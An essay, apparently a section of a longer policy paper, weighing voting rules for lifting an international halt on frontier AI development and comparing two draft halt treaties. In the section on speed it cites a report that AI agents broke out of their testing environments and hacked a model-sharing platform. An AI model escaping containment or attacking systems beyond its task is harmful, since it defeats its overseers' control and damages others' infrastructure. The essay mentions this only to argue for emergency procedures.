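Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 people live in frontier states. If states lift the halt and nothing goes wrong, each frontier resident gains 12 and everyone else gains 2. A catastrophe would leave each person 100 worse off than if nothing had gone wrong. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is 5 per person. Lifting the halt is worth 12 − 5 = +7 to each frontier resident and 2 − 5 = −3 to everyone else.

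The table compares three voting rules. It assumes that everyone agrees on the risk and votes in their own interest, and that the frontier states hold most of the compute and vote in their residents' interests.

| Risk of catastrophe | Each frontier resident | Everyone else, each | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake | Votes by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7 | −3 | Keep, 80 to 20 | Keep, 240 to 140 | Lift |
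| 3% | +9 | −1 | Keep, 80 to 20 | Lift, 180 to 80 | Lift |
| 1% | +11 | +1 | Lift, unanimously | Lift, unanimously | Lift |

With equal votes, the halt stays in place until the risk falls below 2%, when people outside the frontier states start to gain from lifting it. With votes weighted by stake, the halt ends once the risk is below 4%, which matches the average gain of 4 per person. With votes weighted by compute, it ends at any risk below 12%. So at a risk of 8%, the states with the chips would lift the halt even though doing so would make the 100 people worse off on average.

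The three rules give different results only because the benefits are unequal. If everyone gained 4, all three would lift the halt only if the risk were below 4%. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore do as much to settle the dispute as any voting rule.

The rules also agree when the risk is large compared with the benefits. At a 20% risk, lifting the halt leaves each frontier resident worse off by 8 and everyone else by 18, so even votes weighted by compute would keep it. A worse catastrophe lowers the risk needed for agreement. If each person would lose 1,000 instead of 100, frontier residents would want to keep the halt at any risk above 1.2%. People who expect AI to kill everyone therefore have less reason to worry about how to weight votes, if others share their estimate. But if officials in Washington think the risk is 1% and officials in Brasília think it is 20%,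 they will disagree about lifting the halt even if they care equally about everyone, and reweighting votes will not resolve their disagreement about the risk.

Compute measures who can build frontier AI. That is at best a clue to who would gain from it and does not measure who would die, so votes by compute would not approximate votes by stake. Voting by compute also concentrates power more than the shares suggest. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so under majority rule it would win every vote alone, and China's votes would have no more effect than Malawi's. Some blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, similarly let users vote in proportion to the assets they have committed to the system. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few large holders can completely control decisions in such systems without owning everything.

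Even a rule that weights people's votes by their real stakes can leave some people powerless. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. Any two of the three have a majority, so the voter with one vote can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the gap between weight and power is small in large electorates. But a council of a dozen governments is small, so its designers would have to check which members could ever change a result.

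### Measuring stakes

The example took the stakes as given, but in practice someone has to decide how to measure them, and the result at a 3% risk depends on that choice. The table subtracts each person's expected loss from their expected gain. One could instead add the two, since both are ways the decision affects a person. The stakes would then be 15 for frontier residents and 5 for everyone else, and the halt would stay in place by 400 to 300. Tännsjö's measure, the largest difference between a person's possible outcomes, gives everyone a stake of exactly 100, so the proportionality principle itself would require equal votes.

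Only the subtraction satisfies the theorem, but at a 2% risk of catastrophe it would give no vote to someone outside the frontier states, because that person's expected gain and loss cancel out. I find it hard to see how anyone could defend this to the farmer in Malawi, and a supporter of equal votes on lifting a halt could reasonably prefer a measure based on exposure.

The result also depends on f. If each unit of gain or loss counted three times as much for people outside the frontier states, because most of them are poorer, keeping the halt would win by 240 to 180 at a 3% risk. Angell and Huseby object that such a weighting builds one theory of justice into the voting rule before anyone has voted on that theory, even though people disagree about what justice requires. They also object that it could give more votes to a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects than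 to a well-off person whose life plans depend on it. This second objection seems weak, because the formula gives little weight to anyone a decision barely affects unless f favours the badly off to an extreme degree. The first objection is stronger, because governments that cannot agree on a halt's voting rule are unlikely to agree on f.

Weighting votes by stakes might also give the rich too much influence. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would have more influence than some poor people, but they deny that a larger sum of money always means a stronger interest. A billionaire may have less at stake in an investment than a poor community has in a site its way of life depends on. If half of the frontier residents' gain of 12 were money that hardly improved their lives, their real gain would be 6, and at a 3% risk the vote would be 80 to 60 for keeping the halt.

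Applied consistently, the principle would even weight votes by age. A 25-year-old has more years of life to lose in a catastrophe than a 75-year-old, who may have more to gain from faster medical progress. In Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries concludes that the case for giving older voters less weight faces serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote would still be useful even if officials could measure everyone's stakes, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they favour. This argument works for the Cambridge renters, whose homes are obviously at stake whatever they think of tall buildings. It works less well for the invented example, because anyone who has calculated that the outsiders' net stake is 3 already knows that the outsiders lose. Voting adds information only if the weights come from something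 cruder, such as the number of people exposed.

Crude weights can still help. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if estimates of relative stakes are wrong by at most some factor, the worst-case loss of welfare grows by no more than that factor. At a 3% risk in the invented example, lifting the halt gains 180 and keeping it gains 80. Overestimating the outsiders' stakes threefold would lead to wrongly keeping the halt, and people would get a bit less than half of the possible benefit. But estimates of the risk from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which makes the guarantee too loose to be of much use. The proof also assumes that voters know which option is better for them, and people disagree about that in the case of a halt.

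### Exaggerated stakes

If votes were weighted by stakes, governments would have a strong reason to exaggerate theirs. A frontier state could promise cures for every disease, and a state that feared American dominance could overstate the danger. The exaggeration would happen while officials were setting the weights. Once the weights are fixed, Brighouse and Fleurbaey note, a weighted vote between two options gives voters no more reason to misreport their preferences than an ordinary vote does.

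Flanigan and colleagues suggest making voters reveal their stakes by giving each the same budget of voting power to spread over several elections. Putting a weight of w on an election uses up w<sup>2</sup> of the budget. Because large weights use up disproportionately more, voters do best by setting their weights in proportion to their stakes. A voter with a stake of 3 in a halt and 4 in a trade treaty would choose weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which use 0.36 and 0.64 of a budget of 1. The arrangement resembles Goodin and Tanasoca's, but its purpose is to discover stakes, not to equalise power.

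It would probably work badly among governments. The proof assumes that voters know nothing about how others will vote, but diplomats usually have a good idea and would save their budget for votes they expected to be close. The organisers would also need a list of issues on which everyone's total stakes were about equal. Otherwise, a country with much to lose on every issue would have to spread the same budget more thinly than a country that cared about only one.

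Equal votes may sometimes give nearly the same result as votes proportional to stakes, without anyone measuring those stakes, because people with little at stake often don't vote. In the example with a 3% risk, the 20 frontier residents would win an equal vote if 61 of the other 80 abstained. But poor countries may also miss votes because they lack staff or expertise, and in those cases their absence isn't evidence of how much they have at stake.

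### Equal votes as a mark of equal status

Some philosophers would object to unequal votes even if everyone's stakes were known exactly. They value democracy because it allows people to live together as equals. Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny argue that unequal votes create unequal relations. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) write in *Having enough of a say* that giving some people two votes and others one easily conveys the message that those with one vote are lesser citizens.

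Bengtson and Nielsen think that people are entitled to enough of a say, not necessarily an equal one, but they argue that the two usually coincide because the value of a vote depends on how many votes others have. If two people are voting on how to divide a cake and one has a majority of the votes, the other has no influence, whether they have 49% of the votes or 1%. Bengtson and Nielsen also think that a high standard of living cannot make up for too little say. On that view, frontier states could not gain the right to decide alone by handing out free medicines.

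*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* defends the opposite view, that people can relate as equals under unequal votes and that such votes are sometimes more just. This is plausible for city decisions in Cambridge. A homeowner whose vote counts for less on affordable housing has no reason to feel inferior, and his vote will count for more when the city wants to build a road through his garden. But in a vote on a halt, the invented example gives each frontier resident nine times as much say as anyone else over whether to expose everyone to a 3% risk, only because frontier residents have more to gain. No later decision of similar importance would reverse that advantage, so outsiders could reasonably take it as a sign that their lives counted for less.

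*Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025) considers a way to keep votes equal and still take account of stakes. Citizens would first make claims based on their own interests, then weigh everyone's claims as judges, in proportion to how much the decision affects each claimant. In the example at a 3% risk, conscientious outsiders would vote to lift the halt against their own interests, because the frontier residents' gains total 180 and their own losses total only 80. A citizens' assembly might be that impartial, but governments negotiating over their own citizens' survival probably would not be.

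Votes are also only one source of power, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would ideally count threats and bribes too when comparing people's power with their stakes. A frontier state that can threaten to resume training has great power over a halt before anyone votes, so a strict application of the principle would give it fewer formal votes than its people's stakes alone would justify. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit they have no practical method for making these adjustments. A frontier state that disliked its reduced vote could also still walk out.

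## The argument for letting capable states decide

Capability-based weighting gives states votes, seats or vetoes according to their power to build frontier AI or to enforce a halt. The case for it starts from the fact that the United States or China could leave a halt and go on building, whatever the voting rule. Its defenders argue that a halt needs the consent of any state able to break it, and that a rule protects nobody unless someone can enforce it. They add that a few governments can act faster than many, and that the governments closest to the laboratories understand the danger best. These arguments support giving these states different amounts of power over different decisions.

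### Bringing a frontier state in

A government will join a halt only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. Let H stand for how well a state would do under the proposed terms if every later decision went its way, D for what it expects to lose because some decisions go against it, and O for how well it would do outside. The state joins if

H − D ≥ O

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US government values a halt on these terms at 60 and a continued race at 40. It will then accept any decision rule that lowers the halt's value to it by no more than 20. If sharing every decision with China lowers that value by 5 and a council of twenty states lowers it by 15, the US will join under either rule. It will stay out if a majority of UN members could bind it and this lowers the value by 30.

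The same inequality applies to Malawi, but Malawi's refusal would not prevent other states from keeping the halt. If the United States refused, American companies would keep training larger models and China would have little reason to stop, so there would be no halt. A state therefore has a veto in practice if the halt cannot work without it. Scher and colleagues accordingly treat the United States and China as essential parties whose strategic interests any agreement must accommodate.

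This is the best argument for letting capable states decide, but it only limits how much control a frontier state can be expected to give up. In the example, the United States is as certain to join the council of twenty as it is to join a two-state arrangement.

O can also change. If officials in Washington became more frightened of AI and valued the race at only 25, they would tolerate a loss of 35 and accept even the UN vote. Other states could lower O by refusing to sell chips or machines to a country that stayed out. A state can also raise its own O by building more, so a treaty that rewards the power to build gives every government near the frontier a reason to race before signing.

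A frontier state may want other concessions more than votes. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that a slowdown binding the United States and China would freeze the race while the United States still leads, just as China's advantages, such as a fast-growing electricity supply, were becoming clearer. For China, H may therefore be too low for any voting rule to help, though better terms might raise it. Xi Jinping's main requests at the September 2026 summit included looser American controls on chip exports, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

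The inequality supports giving each frontier state a veto over joining the halt, and probably over later changes that would tighten its limits. It gives weaker support to letting frontier states alone decide when to lift the halt. Requiring other states' approval does raise D, because a frontier state could get stuck in a halt it no longer wants. But if it could withdraw after a year's notice, the others could only delay it and cause it some embarrassment. Each frontier state also has something to gain from requiring wider approval, because that makes it harder for its rival to resume development. A government could rationally accept such a rule, even though it would never accept one that forced it to join.

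### Enforcement

A ban protects a farmer in Malawi only if someone can enforce it, but that does not mean the enforcers should decide what it covers or when it ends. Police officers, for example, enforce laws they did not write, and few people think they should write them.

The comparison with police is imperfect because police officers take orders from a government, while no international body can order American or Chinese intelligence services to look for a hidden data centre. A state has to agree to enforce the halt, so it needs a say over what others ask of it. Article 44 of the UN Charter offers a model. Before the Security Council calls on a country outside the Council for troops, it must invite that country to take part in decisions about how to use them. The article is untested because states never concluded the troop agreements it depends on, but a halt treaty could copy the idea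 by giving each state a vote only on the measures it would have to carry out.

The states best able to punish a breach of the halt are also the ones best able to commit one. The United States and China could police each other and everyone else, but if they agreed to overlook a breach or resume early, no outside power could stop them. Their ability to enforce the halt is therefore as much a reason to want a check on them as to trust them with the decision to lift it.

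Other countries hold some of the power to enforce a halt anyway, and if that power earns a state a vote, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a claim to one. The supply of AI chips depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, Japanese companies that make light-sensitive chemicals and processing equipment, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. When the United States set out to slow China's chip industry, it sought help from the Netherlands and Japan, and both introduced their own export controls on chip-making machines in 2023. Scher and colleagues rely on the same concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and they propose controlling exports of chips and of what goes into making them.

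Their claim has limits. The Dutch and Japanese controls followed American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington some legal control over their export. Withholding machines reduces the number of chips a country can make in later years, but it doesn't stop a training run on chips already installed. So the suppliers have a stronger case for a say in setting limits on chips than for a seat on an emergency committee. Beijing also regards Taiwan as part of China and would almost certainly refuse to sit beside it as a state. A rule that gave every enforcer a seat could therefore lose China, one of the two states the halt most needs.

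### Speed

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to approve changes to it, and their draft would begin with a council of just the United States and China. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of approving a change within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve it in time is 81% with two governments and 21% with fifteen.

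But the calculation is really an argument against requiring unanimity. If a majority of the fifteen is enough, approval within the week is almost certain. Two rival governments can also be slower than fifteen. If each has only a 50% chance of approving, both will approve a quarter of the time.

Some decisions need to be fast. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If something similar happened during a halt, a few governments with intelligence services might have to act within hours. A treaty could let them suspend a project at once, provided the suspension lapsed after, say, sixty days unless a larger body confirmed it.

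Deciding whether to lift the halt is less urgent. Delay does harm, including to patients waiting for treatments, but after a halt of several years, another month of deliberation would usually add little to that harm. A mistaken decision to resume development, however, might be impossible to reverse. The case for having few deciders is therefore strong in emergencies but weak for decisions to lift the halt.

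### Knowledge

Much of the evidence about frontier AI stays inside the companies that build it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examined part of a risk report Anthropic published in February and found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. The US government can press an American company for such evidence far more easily than the Brazilian government can. On this argument, the states that host these companies should decide because they know more.

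John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about voters. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested that an unskilled labourer might have one vote, a skilled labourer two, a foreman three, and a lawyer or physician five or six. Mill used occupation as a rough sign of judgement, not to reward wealth. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he kept the idea but added that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else.

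Even under Mill's scheme, frontier states could not decide alone. He wanted nearly every adult to have at least one vote, although he excluded people who could not read or who received poor relief. Applied to states, his scheme would give the United States and China extra votes, but too few to outvote all other states combined.

The standard reply is that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing which treatment is best for a patient does not give a doctor the right to impose it. Estlund also pointed out that a well-educated group could share biases that do more harm than its education does good. Officials in Washington and Beijing may understand their countries' AI programmes better than anyone abroad, but they also want those programmes to win.

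Outsiders can also learn much of what the hosts know. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Some evidence would have to stay secret because it could help others build dangerous systems. That is a reason to limit access to a small, trusted group of inspectors, who could come from any country.

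### Measuring capability

To allocate votes by capability, someone has to measure it. Compute is a measurable but weak proxy. Officials can count chips, and frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones, as Scher and colleagues note. But better algorithms and data keep making models more capable at the same scale of training, so a chip count can miss a small laboratory with better methods.

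Algorithmic progress also changes which states hold a veto in practice. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a seventh of another's compute could match the other's present results in a little under two years, once it had the improved methods. After four years, matching those results would take only about an eightieth of the original compute. A halt that failed to stop this progress would soon need the agreement of many more than two states.

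A better test of capability would not fully solve the problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of a thermometer, on which every degree represents the same increase in heat. Benchmark scores have no such fixed unit, so a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as capable, and "votes in proportion to capability" has no clear meaning. A treaty could still rank states, or give a seat to each one that passes some threshold.

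### Seats for capable states in existing law

The founders of the United Nations gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five can block a Council decision on anything except procedure. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts how a group of states led by the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, tried and failed to limit the veto. They appealed to the equality of sovereign states, while many others believed that order was possible only if the strongest powers upheld it and received special privileges in return.

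Tom Connally, a US senator on the American delegation to the founding conference in San Francisco, made the participation argument bluntly. By his own account, he told the other delegates that they could defeat the veto but would then have torn up the Charter, and he ripped up a draft in front of them. The Charter also draws on the argument from speed. In Article 24, the members give the Council primary responsibility for peace "to ensure prompt and effective action" and agree that it acts on their behalf. So even in this unequal arrangement, the Council's authority formally comes from all the members, not from the strength of the five.

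The permanent seats on the UN Security Council have long outlasted the balance of power that produced them. An article by the Stimson Center notes the irony that a body whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 must deal with technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree. Of the five permanent members, only the United States and China are frontier states in AI today. The other three keep their seats because all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter. A halt treaty that named its privileged states in the same way could still protect them long after others had overtaken them.

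The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, avoided this mistake. Each year its outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, and adds the most advanced member of any region the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats, and a conference of all members elects the other 22. No member has a veto and the Board settles most questions by majority, so technical capability guarantees a state a seat but not control of the Board.

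The IAEA's statute also counts producing source materials, such as uranium, towards how advanced a member is in nuclear technology, so suppliers get some credit alongside states that build reactors. A halt treaty could similarly count making chips and chip-making machines. The ranking is partly political, though. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa. South Africa had the larger nuclear programme, but its apartheid government had become an international outcast.

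Other treaties give capability more weight. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. But of these arrangements, the IAEA Board is the most useful precedent for running a halt, because it includes capable states without letting any one of them block its decisions.

### Great powers as managers of order

In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the Australian scholar Hedley Bull counted management by the great powers among the institutions that keep order between states, alongside war, diplomacy, international law and the balance of power. *Great power management in international society* traces the practice back to the eighteenth century. As Loke explains in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, Bull thought that being a great power took more than strength. Other states must recognise it as having "certain special rights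 and duties", and its own leaders and people must see it that way too. Great powers have to manage their relations with one another, and together they direct their relations with the rest of the world. The United States and China would therefore have to keep their rivalry from wrecking a halt and run it in a way that other states could accept.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, explained world politics by the distribution of power, and he also wrote that the most capable states take on special responsibilities. He thought they do so out of self-interest, to preserve a system that favours them. If Waltz is right, the United States and China will protect the farmer in Malawi only as long as it suits them. On Bull's view the farmer could expect more, because a great power's privileges depend on other states' acceptance, and Loke notes that those states may contest the privileges if the great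 power neglects its responsibilities. Bull was describing what great powers can do, and sometimes do, to sustain order, and did not claim that they usually live up to the role.

Critics doubt that this kind of management differs much from the exercise of power. Alexander Astrov, in an essay for E-International Relations, argues that great powers' dealings with each other, as Bull describes them, are hard to tell apart from the balance of power, and that their dealings with weaker states come close to the strong getting their way. He quotes Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary who helped remake Europe after Napoleon's defeat. Castlereagh recommended treating the lesser states with respect as a body, because this let the great powers "keep the power by concert and management" in their own hands. The lesser states would then give a sort of approval to what the great powers had already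 decided. A consultative assembly attached to a US-Chinese council could easily serve the same purpose.

Later writers tried to make great powers more accountable. *Liberal internationalism, the practice of special responsibilities* treats special responsibilities as a compromise between states' legal equality and their unequal power, and defines a responsibility as something for which others hold an actor to account. On this view, frontier states could have extra powers over a halt only if they had to answer for how they used them. *Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, 2012), a study of American power, adds that such responsibilities need a group of peers to whom the powerful partly owe them. If there were only two frontier states, each would have a single peer, and that peer might want to break the same rule.

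The political scientist Stephen Walt observes in *Review of Special Responsibilities* (2013) that great powers sometimes use claims of special responsibility to escape rules that they expect weaker states to follow. A frontier state might argue, for example, that because it has to enforce the halt, its military needs more advanced AI than anyone else is allowed to build. If a treaty gave frontier states control over exceptions, they would judge that argument themselves.

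### Why power alone is not enough

In the essay *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, published after his death in 2003, the British philosopher Bernard Williams held that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. He did not think that politics should begin from moral ideals. His view seems to give only qualified support to the states that can provide safety, because he also held that a state has to be able to justify its power to everyone it rules, and that its success in dominating them is no justification. If one group simply terrorises another, it has not solved the problem that politics exists to solve. His example was the helots, a people whom the Spartans enslaved and openly treated as enemies. He thought the relation between the Spartans and the helots was closer to war than to government.

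A US-Chinese council would not govern Malawi, but it would decide whether Malawians had to face a risk of death, and it might use force or sanctions against countries that never joined. Williams was writing about states and their own subjects, but this kind of power does not seem to need less justification when the people under it are foreigners.

Williams did not require every legitimate government to be democratic, so his view does not by itself give each state a vote. The two governments might have an adequate justification for starting a halt if they stopped their own companies first and showed others the evidence. If they lifted the halt early for national advantage, they would find that much harder to justify to people who would share the danger but get little of the gain.

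He added that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risks, but would use benefits and, where necessary, sanctions to bring in reluctant ones. A signature obtained by sanctions might help the halt to work, but it would be poor evidence that the signatory recognised the council's right to decide.

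### The US-Chinese talks of 2026

The two frontier states, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI with each other. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Roytburg reports that the United States proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, the meeting produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of their trade truce and a promise to meet again, according to García Herrero.

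Trump and Xi did not agree on limits. Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi then spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control, and The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) described him as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated the call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US government said afterwards that both leaders believed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work.

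Two governments can set up an incident line without anyone else, and for that purpose letting the capable states decide seems sensible. The talks give less support to the idea that small groups act quickly. Two months and two summits produced no limit on training, though no other country could have blocked one. When both governments must agree, the one that wants a limit less determines the outcome. García Herrero concludes that neither intends to slow down, despite Xi's language. If that is right, excluding other states will not produce a limit, because the two governments are unwilling to accept one.

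Many of those other states want to take part. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. At a Security Council meeting that week, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that countries could talk about AI but must not let their talks turn into "global governance". Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports.

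Governments outside the talks have different objections. Pakistan told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as aimed partly at American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Many European leaders would prefer more restraint. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, had endorsed slowing the pace of AI, but García Herrero complains that this had no effect on the summit because Europe has AI rules and little leverage.

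Commentators made the same complaint more generally. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), called the Shenzhen summit both "inconsequential and chilling". Vladimir Putin also attended, although Russia is not a frontier AI state, and Rachman used the nickname "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference where three leaders settled much of Europe's future. He thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

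No middle power can match the United States or China alone, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that such countries can keep meaningful choices if they act together. Some already benefit from the rivalry between the two. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan, which attracts investment from both sides but is in a "very precarious spot". These countries have leverage because they can turn from one power to the other. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a halt and enforced it together, a country that objected to their terms could no longer do that.

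## How draft halt agreements divide the decision

Two draft agreements connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) appeared in 2025. They set the same limits on training, and many of their articles match almost word for word, but their voting rules are almost opposite and give the votes to different states. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September. The later one is the November draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. In a talk before the book came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the work unfinished and said the content of the coming paper might change.

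### Fifteen votes or two

The book treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. The conference would set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no vetoes and one vote each, like every other member. The council would appoint a Director-General by a two-thirds majority to run the technical staff.

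The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no voting conference, only a council that starts with the United States and China. The council acts when both agree, and either can veto decisions by the technical staff. Scher and colleagues write that this division of power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI development may join later, and they leave governments to negotiate who gets a seat. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement makes expansion sound less likely, describing the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. The consensus rule also discourages expansion, because every new member would gain a veto over the existing ones. The two powers could instead invite other states to join debates without a vote.

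Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections, as a precedent for this council. But no member of that board has a veto, so it is a much better precedent for the book treaty.

| Decision | Book treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the training limit | Majority of council members voting (8 if all 15 vote) | Both the United States and China |
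| Allow an exception above the limit | 10 of 15, if the Director-General considers it safe | The technical staff, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Approve a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | Inspectors from both the United States and China, in writing |
| Order a short-notice inspection | 8 of 15 | Both the United States and China |
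| Amend the main text | Every party | Both the United States and China |

### Raising the training limit

If the Director-General proposed raising the limit on training runs from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the council under the book treaty would have 24 hours to reach consensus and would then vote. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would pass the change, even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it. Eight elected members could also lower the limit over the objections of both frontier states.

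A change would need at most eight votes, and it could need fewer because the treaty counts only members "present and voting". Two-thirds of the council, or ten members, make a quorum, so the ten elected members could meet without any permanent member, and six of them could change the limit for the whole world. But any six members could also prevent a vote by staying away. The five permanent members could therefore block any vote with the help of one elected member, although the treaty gives none of them a veto.

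Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would vote, and both would have to agree for a proposal to pass. Other governments could recommend changes, and each would have a representative in the division that classifies research as permitted or forbidden, but either the United States or China could veto that division's decisions too.

Under the book treaty, an exception for one project, such as a large medical model, needs ten votes, while raising the limit for everyone needs at most eight. The ten elected members could grant an exception by themselves, but only if they were unanimous. Eight or nine members could not permit a single medical model, although they could permit every laboratory in the world to train a model of that size. If the drafters meant exceptions to be a safe alternative to relaxing the general rule, they gave the council the wrong incentive.

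The drafts differ on whether a medium-sized training run can start without explicit approval. Under the book treaty, a laboratory may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. A Brazilian laboratory would therefore need permission from two foreign governments whose companies might be its competitors.

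### Ending the halt outright

Both drafts have unlimited duration, and neither contains a rule for when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it in their commentary, but not in the articles. Governments would have to amend the text to end the ban on superintelligence itself.

Under the book treaty, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single rejection defeats it. Every party, including Malawi, could therefore veto an end to the ban. If 190 states had joined and each independently had a 99% chance of not objecting, the amendment would have only a 15% chance of passing.

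Governments that wanted to resume development would thus have a strong reason to avoid the amendment process and raise the limit in steps. According to MIRI, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Two tenfold increases, each passed with eight votes, would make training on that scale legal again. The treaty requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose, but it does not specify how large an increase would count as fundamental. Disputes about implementation go to the council, so the majority that raised the limit would probably also judge whether it had the right to. Unless someone could stop the council from bypassing the amendment process, Malawi's veto would not protect its people.

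Under the amendment article in Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can together change the agreement without any other party's consent, though they must send the other parties an explanation. The commentary describes such revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", which does not match the article. If the article takes precedence over the commentary, the two governments could end the halt for everyone.

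### Inspections and force

A challenge inspection is a search of a suspected site, with access due within 24 hours. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council must approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Finding that a party broke the agreement also requires consensus. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's intelligence services to watch the other. That might work between the United States and China, but other parties would have no way to overrule either. The book treaty requires eight votes for an inspection, and no member could block an inspection of itself alone, although the inspected country would still have to approve the inspectors.

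The drafts have the same rule on force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is building or about to build superintelligence in violation of the rules, any single party may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. The party should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It does not need anyone's permission, so the equal votes in the book treaty do not apply to the most dangerous decision in it. Malawi has the same right to act as the United States, but only a few states have the means to use it.

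The council reviews a strike only after it happens. Under the book treaty, eight members could find that the United States had bombed a data centre without good reason, and the council would report its findings to all the parties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that finding would need American consent.

### Staying out and leaving

Both drafts treat states that never join harshly. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, including the kind in smartphones. An outsider that trained a model above the limit would also be legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 was about four times over the limit, so a country that trained a model of that size could become a target for military action. Scher and colleagues say they are explicit about force partly to strengthen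 deterrence and partly to limit its use. They cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents. Whether states could lawfully do this to a country that had never consented is a separate question.

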